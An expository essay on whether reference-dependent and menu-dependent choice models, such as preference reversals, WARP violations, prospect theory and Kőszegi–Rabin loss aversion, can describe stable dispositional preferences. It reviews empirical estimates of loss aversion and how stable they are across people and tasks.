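# Reference-dependent and menu-dependent choice models as descriptions of dispositional preferences

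## What it means to treat a preference as a disposition to choose

In the theory of choice, a preference is a comparison of options. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea higher and will normally choose it when both are available. Economists usually assume that a person has a single, stable ranking of all the options she might face, and that her choices follow from it. Since about 1970, psychologists and economists have collected many cases that do not fit this assumption. People's choices shift with what they own, what they expected to get, which feature of an option stands out, and what else is on the menu, meaning the set of available options.

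Several formal models describe these shifts. Each replaces the fixed ranking with a rule that takes the circumstances of a choice as input and returns an option. This leaves open whether a person whose choices vary with circumstances has a preference at all. One answer is that a preference is a disposition, a standing tendency to choose in certain ways under certain conditions. A disposition could stay the same while the choices change, just as a thermostat's setting stays the same while the heating goes on and off. This answer is useful only if someone can specify the tendency and confirm that it still holds at a later date.

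### Preference reversals

The preference reversal is one of the oldest and most heavily tested of the awkward findings. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 male students pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value (the average payoff over many plays). In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each for.

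They chose the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of the 173 later asked more money for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Nobody with a single ranking should do this, since she should ask more for the bet she would rather have.

The pattern is too lopsided for carelessness to explain. Lichtenstein and Slovic modelled the responses as random errors around one true preference, and the version that best fit their data made the two kinds of mismatch equally common. In fact, 42.5% of the responses combined choosing the safer bet with pricing the riskier one higher, while 3.1% combined choosing the riskier bet with pricing the safer one higher. The effect also persisted with real money. In a further experiment, 14 students played the bets for cash on a roulette wheel, after going through all the choices and prices three times with reminders of their earlier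 answers, and 11 of them still reversed on some or all of the pairs.

In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, one student chose the safer bet three times out of three and priced it at 400 points each time. For the riskier bet he asked 500, then 650, then 550. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet, which he likes better, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points, and the experimenter could start the round again. The experimenters interviewed eleven of the students about their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing about this "money pump". Two refused, insisting that their first answers were how they really felt.

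In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report that the effect persisted in a Las Vegas casino. For one pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the other. The effect also persisted when the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit it in 1979 by improving the incentives, letting participants declare indifference, and having economists run the sessions.

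To explain this, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually by too little. Choosing between two bets offers no such starting point, so people give more weight to the chances of winning. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic drew a much broader conclusion from two decades of such results. He argued that people facing an unfamiliar or complicated decision construct their preferences on the spot rather than consulting a list they already have, and that the way the question is presented affects the preferences they construct.

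The same pattern appears in choices that don't involve bets. When experimenters asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied that they would choose the programme that saved more lives. A planner would draw opposite conclusions from the two surveys about which programme the public prefers.

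### The dispositional reply

The claim that people construct their answers leaves open whether the same person would construct the same answer again in the same circumstances. The student with the 400-point bet gave the same answer three times, and although his prices for the riskier bet varied, they never fell below 500. If people construct their answers in a regular way, that regularity may itself be the preference.

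The philosopher Guala, in *Preferences* (2019), supplies the concept this reply needs. To say that salt is soluble is to say that it dissolves when someone puts it in water, and one can know that without knowing any chemistry. Guala writes the general form as

C [+ causal basis] → B,

where C is the set of triggering circumstances, B is the behaviour, and the brackets mark the mechanism in between, which the statement leaves unspecified. Preferences have this form, and their mechanisms can vary a good deal. His example is Tony, who once fell ill after a pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since: first out of disgust, then because he remembered the illness and thought it over, and finally out of habit. Three different processes produced the refusals, and it is still correct to say that Tony has a preference against pepperoni pizza.

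Guala's dispositions are also belief-dependent, so C includes what the person believes. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but goes to Bella Napoli because he thinks Vesuvio has closed for the night. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences. This is the standard objection to behaviourism, the view that a preference is just a pattern of choices. The behaviourist can add beliefs to the circumstances of the choice, but beliefs are unobservable psychological states, which behaviourism was supposed to do without.

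Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the rival position, mentalism, which holds that preferences are states of mind as real as the electrons in physics. They distinguish two claims that behaviourists tend to conflate, and reject both. The first is that choices are the only admissible evidence in economics, and the second is that choices are all there is for economics to describe. Someone could accept the first to keep the discipline tidy and still reject the second, just as a palaeontologist who has only fossils to study still makes claims about the animals that left them.

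The three views would study the reversing student differently. A strict behaviourist would record only his choices, and his prices insofar as they count as choices. Dietrich and List would also admit what he says about his reasons and, in principle, physiological and brain data. One of the students explained that his valuation of the riskier bet changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something". Guala would use such remarks too. He thinks that knowing the mechanism usually helps one describe the disposition correctly, but that the mechanism need not be mental. For example, a hiring committee whose three members rank Smith, Jones and Brown in different orders, and which votes on two candidates at a time, may put Smith over Jones, Jones over Brown and Brown over Smith. The voting rule explains this cycle, and interviews about the members' mental shortcuts would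 not reveal that.

Philosophers disagree about how much this dispute matters. Clarke, in *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, argues that Dietrich and List's mentalism, which identifies mental states by the role they play, collapses into claims about inputs and outputs unless its defenders restrict what may count as a mental variable, and that these restrictions commit them to risky claims about the brain. Like Guala, Clarke thinks the dispute is mainly about method. That seems right for present purposes. All sides can agree that there is a mapping from circumstances to choices, and that psychological evidence is useful when several mappings fit the same choices.

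The dispositional reply has a drawback. It drops the requirement that a person's choices agree with one another and requires instead that a fixed rule connect those choices to the person's circumstances. If every new question needed a new rule, calling the preference a "disposition" would add no information.

### Choice functions, frames and WARP

To see what such a rule could look like, some notation helps. Let A be a menu and let c(A) be the option a person takes from it, or the set of options she would be equally willing to take. The function c is a choice function. Dietrich and List discuss a well-known example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest can take a large, a medium or a small apple. Out of politeness he leaves the large one:

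c({large, medium, small}) = medium.

When the large apple has gone, he leaves the medium one:

c({medium, small}) = small.

These two choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). The axiom requires that if a person chooses x when y is available, she chooses y from a menu containing x only if she would also be willing to choose x from it. The guest chose the medium apple when the small one was available, then chose the small one from a menu that still included the medium.

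WARP matters because of what it is equivalent to. As Schenone (2024), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, restates the classic result, choices from all the menus satisfy WARP exactly when there is one complete and transitive ranking and the person always takes whatever ranks highest among the available options. (A complete ranking compares every pair of options. A transitive one puts x at least as high as z whenever x is at least as high as y and y at least as high as z.)

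Suppose there are three options and no ties. If the choices from pairs ran in a circle, with x chosen over y, y over z and z over x, then whatever the person chose from the full menu, she would have chosen some other option over it in a pair, which violates WARP. So under WARP the choices from pairs form a ranking. The top option in that ranking must also be her choice from all three, or WARP would fail again. Of the 24 possible ways to choose one option from each of the three pairs and from the full menu, only six satisfy WARP, one for each possible ranking.

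Schenone's contribution is to distinguish two ways of failing. In one example, a shopper's choices between pairs of fruit form a ranking with apples at the top and dates at the bottom, but from the full set of four fruits she is willing to take either apples or dates. In the other, a traveller picks Amsterdam over Brussels and is indifferent between Korea and each of them. Her pairwise choices do not form a ranking, although she never takes an option when she would pick another available one over it in a pairwise choice. The polite guest resembles the shopper. If his habit is to leave the largest apple and take the next one down, his pairwise choices rank small over medium over large, but he takes the medium apple when all three are on the plate.

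Plenty of these choices depend on more than the menu. The guest at home, alone with the fruit bowl, takes the largest apple. So we extend the function to c(A, f), where the frame f stands for the rest of the context: who is watching, how someone has described the options, what the person owns or expects, what sort of answer she has to give. A rule that returns an option, or a probability for each option, for every such context is a context-to-choice function. The preference reversal then takes two lines, if we count the bet with the higher price as the one chosen:

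c({safer, riskier}, choosing) = safer

c({safer, riskier}, pricing) = riskier.

A 1990 test by Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman, which Slovic reports, bears on whether this does more than label the inconsistency. They studied people who had chosen the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the riskier one, and looked at their choices between each bet and a sum of cash between the two prices. Someone who takes the riskier bet over the cash, and the cash over the safer bet, is choosing in a circle, since she had already picked the safer bet over the riskier. Someone who takes the cash over the riskier bet, after asking for more than that sum, has set a price that doesn't match her choices. Only 10% of the reversals were circles. The other 90% came from a mismatch between pricing and choosing, mostly because people had overpriced the riskier bet. Most of the inconsistency was therefore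 between the two frames, and within the choosing frame most of these people were consistent enough for a ranking to fit.

In the dinner party example, by contrast, the guest violates WARP within a single frame. No ranking of the three apples describes his choices unless "the medium apple when it is the largest" counts as a different option from "the medium apple", but a simple rule that takes the menu as an input does describe them. Guala's hiring committee likewise shows that a function from contexts to choices can be regular without being a ranking. As long as the committee's members and voting procedure stay the same, anyone can predict its decision on each pair of candidates, even though no ranking of the candidates fits those decisions.

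People also waver, so many models give each option a probability of being chosen instead of picking out a single option. The usual consistency condition is then the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on the menu. Suppose a diner chooses fish 40% of the time, pasta 20% and steak 40%, so her odds of fish against pasta are two to one. If the kitchen runs out of steak, IIA requires those odds to stay the same, which means she chooses fish about 67% of the time and pasta about 33%.

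### When a function counts as stable

The weakness of the form c(A, f) is that, if f can be anything, some function of this form fits every possible record of choices. Three conditions distinguish a stable function from one that only relabels the record.

The contexts have to be describable before the choice. "Choosing" and "pricing" meet this requirement because the experimenter knows which question she is about to ask. "The frame in which he felt like taking the riskier bet" does not, because she can identify that frame only after he has chosen.

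The parameters have to carry over to new contexts and later dates. Clarke illustrates why this is useful with Eve, who gets utility 100 from hearing an Aerosmith song and 80 from a Beyoncé song, thinks there is a 25% chance that the top card of a deck is a diamond, and always takes the option with the highest expected utility. A gamble that plays Beyoncé on a diamond and Aerosmith otherwise is worth 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 100 = 95 to her, and the reverse gamble is worth 85. Together with getting either song for certain, these gambles make four options, worth 100, 95, 85 and 80. As long as her tastes and beliefs stay the same, the two utilities, the probability and the rule determine her choice from all eleven menus that contain at least two of the options, including menus she has never seen. Clarke points out that tastes can change, for instance if Eve falls in with a crowd of Beyoncé fans, so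 anyone using the numbers next year needs some reason to think they still hold.

The function also has to rule out some choices. Requiring choices among three options to follow a ranking excludes 18 of the 24 possible patterns. If the function allows a separate pattern for every frame, with nothing connecting them, it excludes none. The polite guest's rule meets this requirement because it forbids him to take the large apple from a plate holding only a large and a small one.

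A mere list of past choices meets none of the three conditions. It identifies each context only as the occasion on which a certain choice was made, so nobody can recognise the context in advance. It has no parameters to apply to new contexts. It is compatible with any next choice, because that choice can just be added to the list. Someone who says that tomorrow's decision resembles the third entry more than the fifth is going beyond the list and beginning to propose a function.

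Preference reversals do reasonably well by this standard, at least in the laboratory. Slovic and his colleagues thought that payoffs weigh more in pricing because prices and payoffs are both in dollars. If so, bets with prizes such as cinema passes or dinners should produce fewer reversals, and the rate fell from 41% to 24%. The same idea implies reversals without any risk, between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. In that experiment, 74% of people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years, while 75% put the higher price on the later payment, so the explanation applies to deferred payments as well as bets. However, two research teams eliminated reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Either the amount of feedback belongs in the description of the context, or the participants learned and the disposition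 itself changed. A modeler has to choose between these explanations before predicting what those participants would do in a new experiment a month later.

Conditions like these also matter outside economics, because machine-learning engineers now fit functions to human choices on a large scale. A learned reward is a function fitted to human choices or comparisons that scores outcomes and then serves to train or steer an AI system. Typically people see two outcomes, such as two answers to the same question, and pick the better one. The engineers then look for scores r that make those picks likely under a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

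P(x over y) = e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

If x scores 2 and y scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so people are predicted to pick x in roughly 73 comparisons out of 100. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. For larger menus, the formula becomes e^r(x) divided by the sum of such terms for every option, and it satisfies IIA. In this basic form, each outcome has a single score that does not depend on the frame f.

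## Fitting loss aversion when the reference point is known

A score that ignores the frame cannot describe someone who puts a higher price on a mug once she owns it. The smallest change that fixes this is to let the frame contain one item, a reference point, which is the outcome against which she measures gains and losses. In a simple experiment, the natural reference point is whatever she has when the choice begins. When people expect something other than what they have, the reference point is harder to choose, but the arithmetic is much the same once the modeller has chosen one.

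### The value function

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, the best-known model of this kind, in 1979, after collecting people's answers to hypothetical questions. *Reference-Dependent Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Sprenger, 2018) describes two of these questions whose answers are hard to explain if people care only about final wealth. In one, people imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a sure 500 more and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the other, they imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. Counting the initial amount, both questions offer a choice between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people took the sure amount in the first question and the gamble in the second.

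Prospect theory assigns value to changes from the reference point r. Leaving aside how people treat probabilities, a gamble that pays x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on is worth

V = p₁v(x₁ − r) + p₂v(x₂ − r) + …

The value function v is zero at the reference point and has two further properties. The first is diminishing sensitivity: each extra unit of gain or loss matters less the further the person already is from the reference point. The second is loss aversion: a loss hurts more than a gain of the same size pleases. A common formula with both properties, where x is now the change from the reference point, is

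v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

The exponents α and β are usually below 1, which produces the diminishing sensitivity. The loss-aversion coefficient λ is how many times as much a loss weighs as an equal gain. If both exponents are 0.88, Tversky and Kahneman's later estimate, a sure gain of 500 is worth about 237 and an even chance of 1,000 is worth about 218, so people take the sure gain. For losses, the same numbers are multiplied by −λ, so people take the gamble. Because λ multiplies both options in the loss question, it has no effect on that choice and can be estimated only from choices that mix gains with losses.

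According to O'Donoghue and Sprenger, Kahneman and Tversky were least confident about the loss aversion part of their theory. Economists have used that part most, often setting α and β to 1 so that v consists of two straight lines with a kink at zero.

In 1991 Tversky and Kahneman extended loss aversion to choices without risk, where a person trades one good for another. They counted gains and losses separately for each good. Someone who sells a mug loses a mug and gains money, and the loss weighs more than it would if she first worked out the net change. Their model allowed a different λ for each good.

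Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, tightened this up. They write the utility of getting c when the reference point is r as

u(c|r) = m(c) + n(c|r),

where m is consumption utility, the value of the outcome apart from any comparison, and n is gain–loss utility. Both are sums over the separate goods. For each good k, gain–loss utility depends only on the change in consumption utility:

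n_k = μ(m_k(c_k) − m_k(r_k)).

The function μ is the same for all goods. Kőszegi and Rabin motivate this by comparing an even bet to win or lose a paper clip with an even bet to win or lose a $10 bill. People are probably more willing to risk the paper clip, because it matters less to them. A model in which gain–loss utility is unrelated to consumption utility gives no reason to expect this difference.

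They assume that μ is continuous, always increasing, and zero when nothing has changed. Loss aversion takes two forms. For larger stakes, an even chance of gaining or losing some amount of utility gets worse as the amount grows. For very small stakes, the slope of μ just below zero is λ times the slope just above it, with λ greater than 1. Diminishing sensitivity means that μ flattens out in both directions. Kőszegi and Rabin also offer a simpler alternative, constant sensitivity, in which μ is a straight line on each side of zero:

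μ(z) = ηz for gains, and μ(z) = ηλz for losses.

Here η is the weight of gain–loss utility relative to consumption utility. If η is 0 or λ is 1, the person chooses like someone with an ordinary fixed ranking.

Consumption utility can outweigh loss aversion when the stakes are high. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine someone whose reference level of water is a quart below what she needs to survive. She would be far happier to gain a quart than unhappy to lose one, whatever the value of λ.

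The model also rules out trading a mug for a pen and then, with the pen as the new reference point, trading it back. If a person who has one bundle of goods would give it up for another, she strictly prefers the other bundle once it becomes her reference point. The model does allow a person to refuse to trade in either direction.

### One mug, three prices

Suppose a mug has a consumption utility of 3, each dollar has a consumption utility of 1, η is 1 and λ is 2. On top of the change in consumption utility, a gain then adds the amount gained again, and a loss subtracts twice the amount lost. Three people have these tastes. An owner can sell her mug for p dollars, a buyer can buy one for p dollars, and a chooser, who has neither, can take either a mug or p dollars.

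| Person | Utility if she ends up with the mug | Utility if she does not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 3 | p + p − (2 × 3) = 2p − 6 | sells at $4.50 or more |
| Buyer | 3 − p + 3 − 2p = 6 − 3p | 0 | buys at $2 or less |
| Chooser | 3 + 3 = 6 | p + p = 2p | is indifferent at $3 |

The owner who keeps her mug has no gain or loss, so she gets only its consumption utility. If she sells, she gets the money's consumption utility and also counts the money as a gain, but she feels the loss of the mug at double weight. The buyer counts the mug as a gain and the payment as a loss. The chooser can only gain, so the loss-aversion coefficient λ doesn't affect her.

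A single function with fixed parameters has produced three prices for the same mug. In general, the owner's price is the mug's consumption utility multiplied by k = (1 + ηλ)/(1 + η), and the buyer's price is that utility divided by k. With the parameters used here, k is 1.5.

The gap between selling and buying prices is the endowment effect. The economist Richard Thaler named it in 1980, with the example of a man who had bought wine at about $5 a bottle and refused to sell it for $100, although he had never paid more than $35 for a bottle. Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler ran experiments in 1990 with mugs and pens, and their sellers typically asked two or three times what buyers would pay. A later survey of 50 studies found a median ratio of 2.6. Comparing sellers with choosers controls for wealth, because a seller is one mug richer than a buyer, while sellers and choosers both decide whether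 to go home with the mug or with money.

The choosers also allow a sharper test of whether one λ applies to mugs and money alike. If it does, the seller's price should be k times the chooser's, and the chooser's price k times the buyer's. In the example, the three prices are 4.50, 3 and 2, so k is 1.5. O'Donoghue and Sprenger report that the early experiments found a large gap between sellers and choosers but only a small one between choosers and buyers. Tversky and Kahneman took this to mean that people might not be loss-averse about money at all.

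Using a separate λ for each good would fit the prices, but it has drawbacks. Setting λ to 1 for money and leaving it at 2 for mugs raises the buyer's price in the example to $3. The seller's price is then only 1.5 times the buyer's, and raising it to twice the buyer's price requires a λ of 3 for mugs. The model also becomes less informative, because λ for mugs can no longer be used to predict choices about money. And if people weren't loss averse about money, it would be strange that so many of them turn down favourable bets in which they could lose some. Kőszegi and Rabin's answer is that buyers don't experience planned spending as a loss, so the problem becomes how to specify the reference point rather than λ.

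Lunn and Lunn, in *What Can I Get For It?*, found another pattern that a single λ would not predict. People with relatively low choosing prices set proportionally higher selling prices, and people with relatively high choosing prices set proportionally lower buying prices. In the mug model, these proportions don't depend on how much someone likes the mug. Random error might explain some of the pattern, since a person whose choosing price is too low by chance will seem to have an inflated selling price. Lunn and Lunn instead attribute it to people trying to maximize their surplus from a trade.

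### Measuring λ from gambles

Most researchers measure λ with bets on a coin toss. If value is linear in both gains and losses and the reference point is the status quo, a person accepts an even chance of winning X or losing Y when 0.5X − 0.5λY is positive, that is, when X > λY. Someone with a λ of 2 is indifferent between taking and refusing a bet to win $20 or lose $10, and the same is true of a bet to win $2,000 or lose $1,000.

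Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that ordinary risk aversion, in which each extra dollar of wealth is worth a little less than the last, fails to explain why people refuse small bets. Suppose someone maximises expected utility over her final wealth and, at any level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Rabin proved that she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so a kink at the reference point is a better explanation of why people refuse the small bet.

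The kink also implies that a person can refuse a bet once but accept two of them together. Someone with a λ of 2.5 refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, since its value to her is 100 − 125 = −25. Two such tosses together give a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. Their combined value to her is 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so she accepts the pair, but only if she thinks of the two tosses as one bet. Experimenters have found that people are much more willing to accept such bets when they are explicitly offered as a package. To predict a series of decisions from λ, a modeller therefore needs to know how the person groups them.

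The value of λ also depends on the model. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the person in the mug example counts a $10 win as 20 and a $10 loss as 30, including consumption utility. She accepts a coin toss when the win is more than 1.5 times the loss, so an experimenter using the prospect-theory formula would report a λ of 1.5, which is k, although λ in her gain–loss function is 2. If η is 1, a measured λ of 1.955 corresponds to 2.91 in the gain–loss function.

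Experimenters often use a price list, a series of similar choices in which one amount changes. In *Individual-level loss aversion in riskless and risky choices*, Gächter, Johnson and Herrmann (2021) offered customers of a German car manufacturer six coin tosses. Each toss paid €6 for a win, and the possible loss rose from €2 to €7. The median customer accepted losses of up to €4 and refused a loss of €5. Taking €4.50 as the limit gives a λ of 6/4.5, or 1.33.

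That number depends on assumptions about the rest of the value function and about probabilities. In prospect theory, people may treat a 50% chance of winning as if it counted for more or less than a 50% chance of losing. The general formula for someone who is just willing to accept a coin toss is

λ = (weight on winning / weight on losing) × (G^α / L^β),

where G is the gain and L the loss. Gächter and colleagues recalculated the median customer's λ with estimates from other studies. Mild curvature raised it from 1.33 to 1.37. Giving the chance of winning only 86% of the weight of the chance of losing brought it down to 1.15, and the two adjustments together gave 1.18. Her choices are the same in all four cases, and much of what looks like loss aversion under the simplest assumptions could be pessimism about the coin.

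Curvature also makes λ depend on the unit of money if the exponents for gains and losses differ. With the exponents that Gächter and colleagues used, 0.95 for gains and 0.92 for losses, the median customer's λ of 1.37 becomes about 1.58 if the analyst enters the amounts in cents. Many researchers therefore use the same exponent for both, which avoids the problem.

Careless or random answers can also look like loss aversion. In the list of six tosses, a person can switch from accepting to refusing at seven places, including accepting all and refusing all, and five of these count as loss-averse. Someone who picked among the seven with equal probability would therefore look loss-averse 71% of the time, which is also the share of customers that Gächter and colleagues classified as loss-averse. That share alone is weak evidence of loss aversion, but the customers were not answering at random,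 since their switching points cluster in the middle of the list and correlate with their prices for a toy car.

Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, make a related criticism of earlier work. One large survey offered people 56 gambles, none of which had a negative expected value, so it couldn't show whether anyone would accept bets that lose money on average, which is the clearest sign that a person weighs losses less than gains. Chapman and colleagues instead used an adaptive test that chose each question based on the person's earlier answers. Some questions involved only gains or only losses, which helps to separate curvature from λ, and the test could offer very bad bets to people who kept accepting bad ones.

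### How large λ is, and in whom

For a long time, the standard figure for λ was 2.25. Tversky and Kahneman published it in 1992 as the median for 25 graduate students who answered questions about hypothetical gambles, and financial economists were still using it in simulations almost thirty years later.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collects 607 estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ from 150 articles published or circulated between 1992 and 2017. The estimated mean is 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies were strongly related to the size of the estimate. The working-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), gives more detail. The median of the raw estimates is 1.69, below the mean because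 a few high values pull the mean up, and 93.9% of the estimates are above 1. Studies of selling and buying prices are missing because most were not designed to estimate λ, and Brown's team did not want to impose a model on them.

The narrow interval describes the average across studies, and individual people vary much more. The average also depends on the method. In an earlier meta-analysis, Lukasz Walasek and colleagues fitted the same version of prospect theory to the raw data behind 19 estimates and got an average of 1.31.

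Chapman and colleagues gave their adaptive test to representative samples of American adults and to students at the University of Pittsburgh. People with a λ below 1 are gain-seeking, meaning they give a gain more weight than a loss of the same size. On the full 20-question test, 57% of the general sample were gain-seeking, compared with 32% of the students. On a shorter version, the shares were 47% and 55% in two general samples and 22% and 16% in two student samples.

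The difference is visible in answers to a single question, without fitting a model. When Chapman and colleagues offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, 60% of the general sample accepted, but only 28% of the students did. The 87 experts they had asked to predict these figures, mostly economists, were close for the students, at 31%, but guessed 30% for the general sample. The general sample's higher acceptance rate does not simply reflect a taste for gambling, since only 39% of that sample preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, compared with 49% of the students.

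The gain-seeking that Chapman and colleagues found in the public does not seem to come from participants treating the points they could lose as house money. The researchers gave participants points before any question with a possible loss, as most experimenters do. But a model in which participants considered that they could not really lose fitted the choices very poorly, and conventional price lists also classified about half of the public as gain-seeking. The students had the same kind of endowment and behaved differently.

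These results are compatible with the meta-analysis, because most of the older evidence comes from students and laboratories, and the average λ can be above 1 even when many people are below it. In eleven earlier studies that reported individual values, about a third of participants were gain-seeking. A λ of about 2 describes the average study reasonably well but is a poor guess for a randomly chosen American.

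### Stability over time and across tasks

If λ is part of a disposition, a person's value should stay roughly the same from one measurement to the next. Chapman and colleagues retested one of their samples after six months, and the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.38. The correlations for risk aversion (0.41) and impatience (0.45) were about as low. The second test gave the same classification to 71% of the people first classified as gain-seeking and 67% of those first classified as loss-averse, where guessing would get about half right. Measurement error lowers all of these numbers, so people's underlying attitudes are probably more stable than their scores.

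Other researchers report similar results. Rakow, Cheung and Restelli (2020), in *Losing my loss aversion*, had participants accept or refuse 64 gambles in each of two sessions. The study varied whether the gains or the losses covered the wider range and whether the stakes were in pennies or pounds. Participants were modestly consistent between sessions. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) studied risk preferences in general, comparing data from many panels of people who had answered the same questions more than once. Behavioural tasks such as gambles gave less stable results over time than people's own descriptions of how much risk they take, and the different measures agreed poorly with one another.

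There is some evidence that λ correlates with people's behavior and experiences outside the survey. In Chapman and colleagues' sample, gain-seeking people had gambled more recently, held more of their savings in stocks and had suffered more financial shocks. The correlations are small, around 0.12 for gambling, but the same survey's measure of risk aversion did not predict gambling. The direction of causation is unclear, because people may also become less sensitive to losses after suffering many of them.

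If λ is a general attitude to losses, people with a high λ for gambles should also show a large endowment effect. Gächter and colleagues tested this by offering 360 of the car customers the six coin tosses and asking them for a selling price and a buying price for a toy car. The ratio of selling to buying price had a median of 1.73. Its rank correlation with λ from the coin tosses was 0.677, which is very high for measures of this kind.

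The sizes also fit Kőszegi and Rabin's model near the middle of the distribution, but the fit is much worse away from it. With a single λ for cars and money, the ratio of selling price to buying price should be the square of the λ measured from coin tosses, because loss aversion multiplies the selling price by that λ and divides the buying price by it. The square of the median λ, 1.33, is 1.77, very close to the observed price ratio of 1.73. Customers who accepted all six tosses have a measured λ of at most 0.86, so they should have sold for about three quarters of their buying price or less, but their average ratio was 1.05.

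Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, found no such correlation. They asked 4,000 American adults for selling and buying prices for lottery tickets and measured their λ for gambles in three ways. They chose lottery tickets so that both measurements would be about money, which should make a connection easier to find. Every sample showed a clear endowment effect, but it was unrelated to λ, even after correcting for measurement error. The selling and buying prices were unrelated or slightly negatively related to each other.

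The prices were more than noise, however. *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, a 2017 version of the study by Chapman, Dean and colleagues, reports that each price was relatively stable over time and strongly related to certain other questions about risk, with correlations of up to 0.66. Selling prices correlated with the sure amounts people said they would accept in place of a lottery, and buying prices with the lotteries they said they would accept in place of a sure amount. People seem to treat whichever option the experimenter holds fixed as the thing they already own. This looks much like the preference reversals, where people were fairly regular within pricing and within choosing but not between them.

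If the endowment effect does not come from λ, one candidate explanation is cautious utility, a theory in which a person is unsure what a good is worth to her and chooses cautiously. If she thinks a ticket is worth between $2 and $5, she won't sell it for less than $5 or pay more than $2 for it. Her caution about gambles that mix gains with losses can then be separate from the endowment effect.

The two studies may conflict because toy cars differ from lottery tickets, but Dietmar Fehr and Dorothea Kübler found no connection in a representative German sample using a task based on exchanging one thing for another. Intelligence may matter, since the connection did appear faintly among the top 5–10% of the Americans on an IQ measure, and also in some groups of students. The format of the German interviews may also have contributed, because a customer who tends to say no will refuse to sell, buy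 or toss the coin, and so will score high on both measures without any special dislike of losses. The correlates of λ don't settle the matter, because more educated people were less loss-averse among the car customers but more loss-averse in the American surveys.

To judge whether λ belongs to the person or the task, it helps to divide it into parts. For person i in task t, one could write

log λ(i, t) = a(i) + b(t) + c(i, t) + error,

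where a is the person's general attitude to losses, b is the effect of the task on everybody, and c is the way this person responds to this kind of task. There is good evidence for b. Lopsided sets of gambles raise the estimates, and the mug experiments seem to need a larger λ for mugs than for money. A similar dependence affects the rest of prospect theory. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, examined 812 sets of estimates of curvature and probability weighting, and the best predictor they found was the method that the experimenters had used to elicit the choices. Even after they took a broad set of study features into account, about half of the variation in curvature and almost four fifths of the variation in probability weighting remained unexplained.

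The six-month correlation of 0.38 shows that something about the person persists, but people answered the same kind of question both times, so separating a from c requires comparisons between tasks. The American surveys deserve more weight here than the data on car customers, since they cover far more people, use several measures of λ and correct for error. They suggest that a is small for most people and that c is larger. On this evidence, λ is a noisy but real characteristic of a person facing a particular kind of choice. A modeller who has measured someone's λ with coin tosses can use it to predict how she will respond to more coin tosses next year, and perhaps how often she buys scratch cards, but has little basis for predicting the price she will ask for a mug she owns.

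## Choosing a rule for the reference point so that the model can be wrong

The mug and coin-toss experiments rely on the assumption that people measure gains and losses from what they have when the choice begins. Outside the laboratory, several reference points are often plausible. A taxi driver who earns $150 in a shift has gained $150 compared with staying at home, lost $50 compared with a target of $200, and gained $20 compared with yesterday's $130. If a modeller may pick among these after seeing when the driver went home, she can explain any decision he makes, so a good fit is no evidence for her model.

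### Why a free reference point fits every choice

Freeman (2016), in *Preferred Personal Equilibrium and Simple Choices*, gives a very short proof. Let v(x|r) be the value of option x when the reference point is r, and set

v(x|x) = 1, and v(y|x) = 0 for every other option y.

Each option is then worth 1, more than any other, when it is the reference point. If the reference point for each menu is whatever the person chose from it, she always picks the option worth 1, so the model fits. Suppose she takes tea from a menu of tea and coffee, coffee from a menu of tea, coffee and juice, and juice from a menu of coffee and juice. The reference points are tea, coffee and juice, and different choices would have given different reference points. The modeller has one free reference point for each choice that needs explaining.

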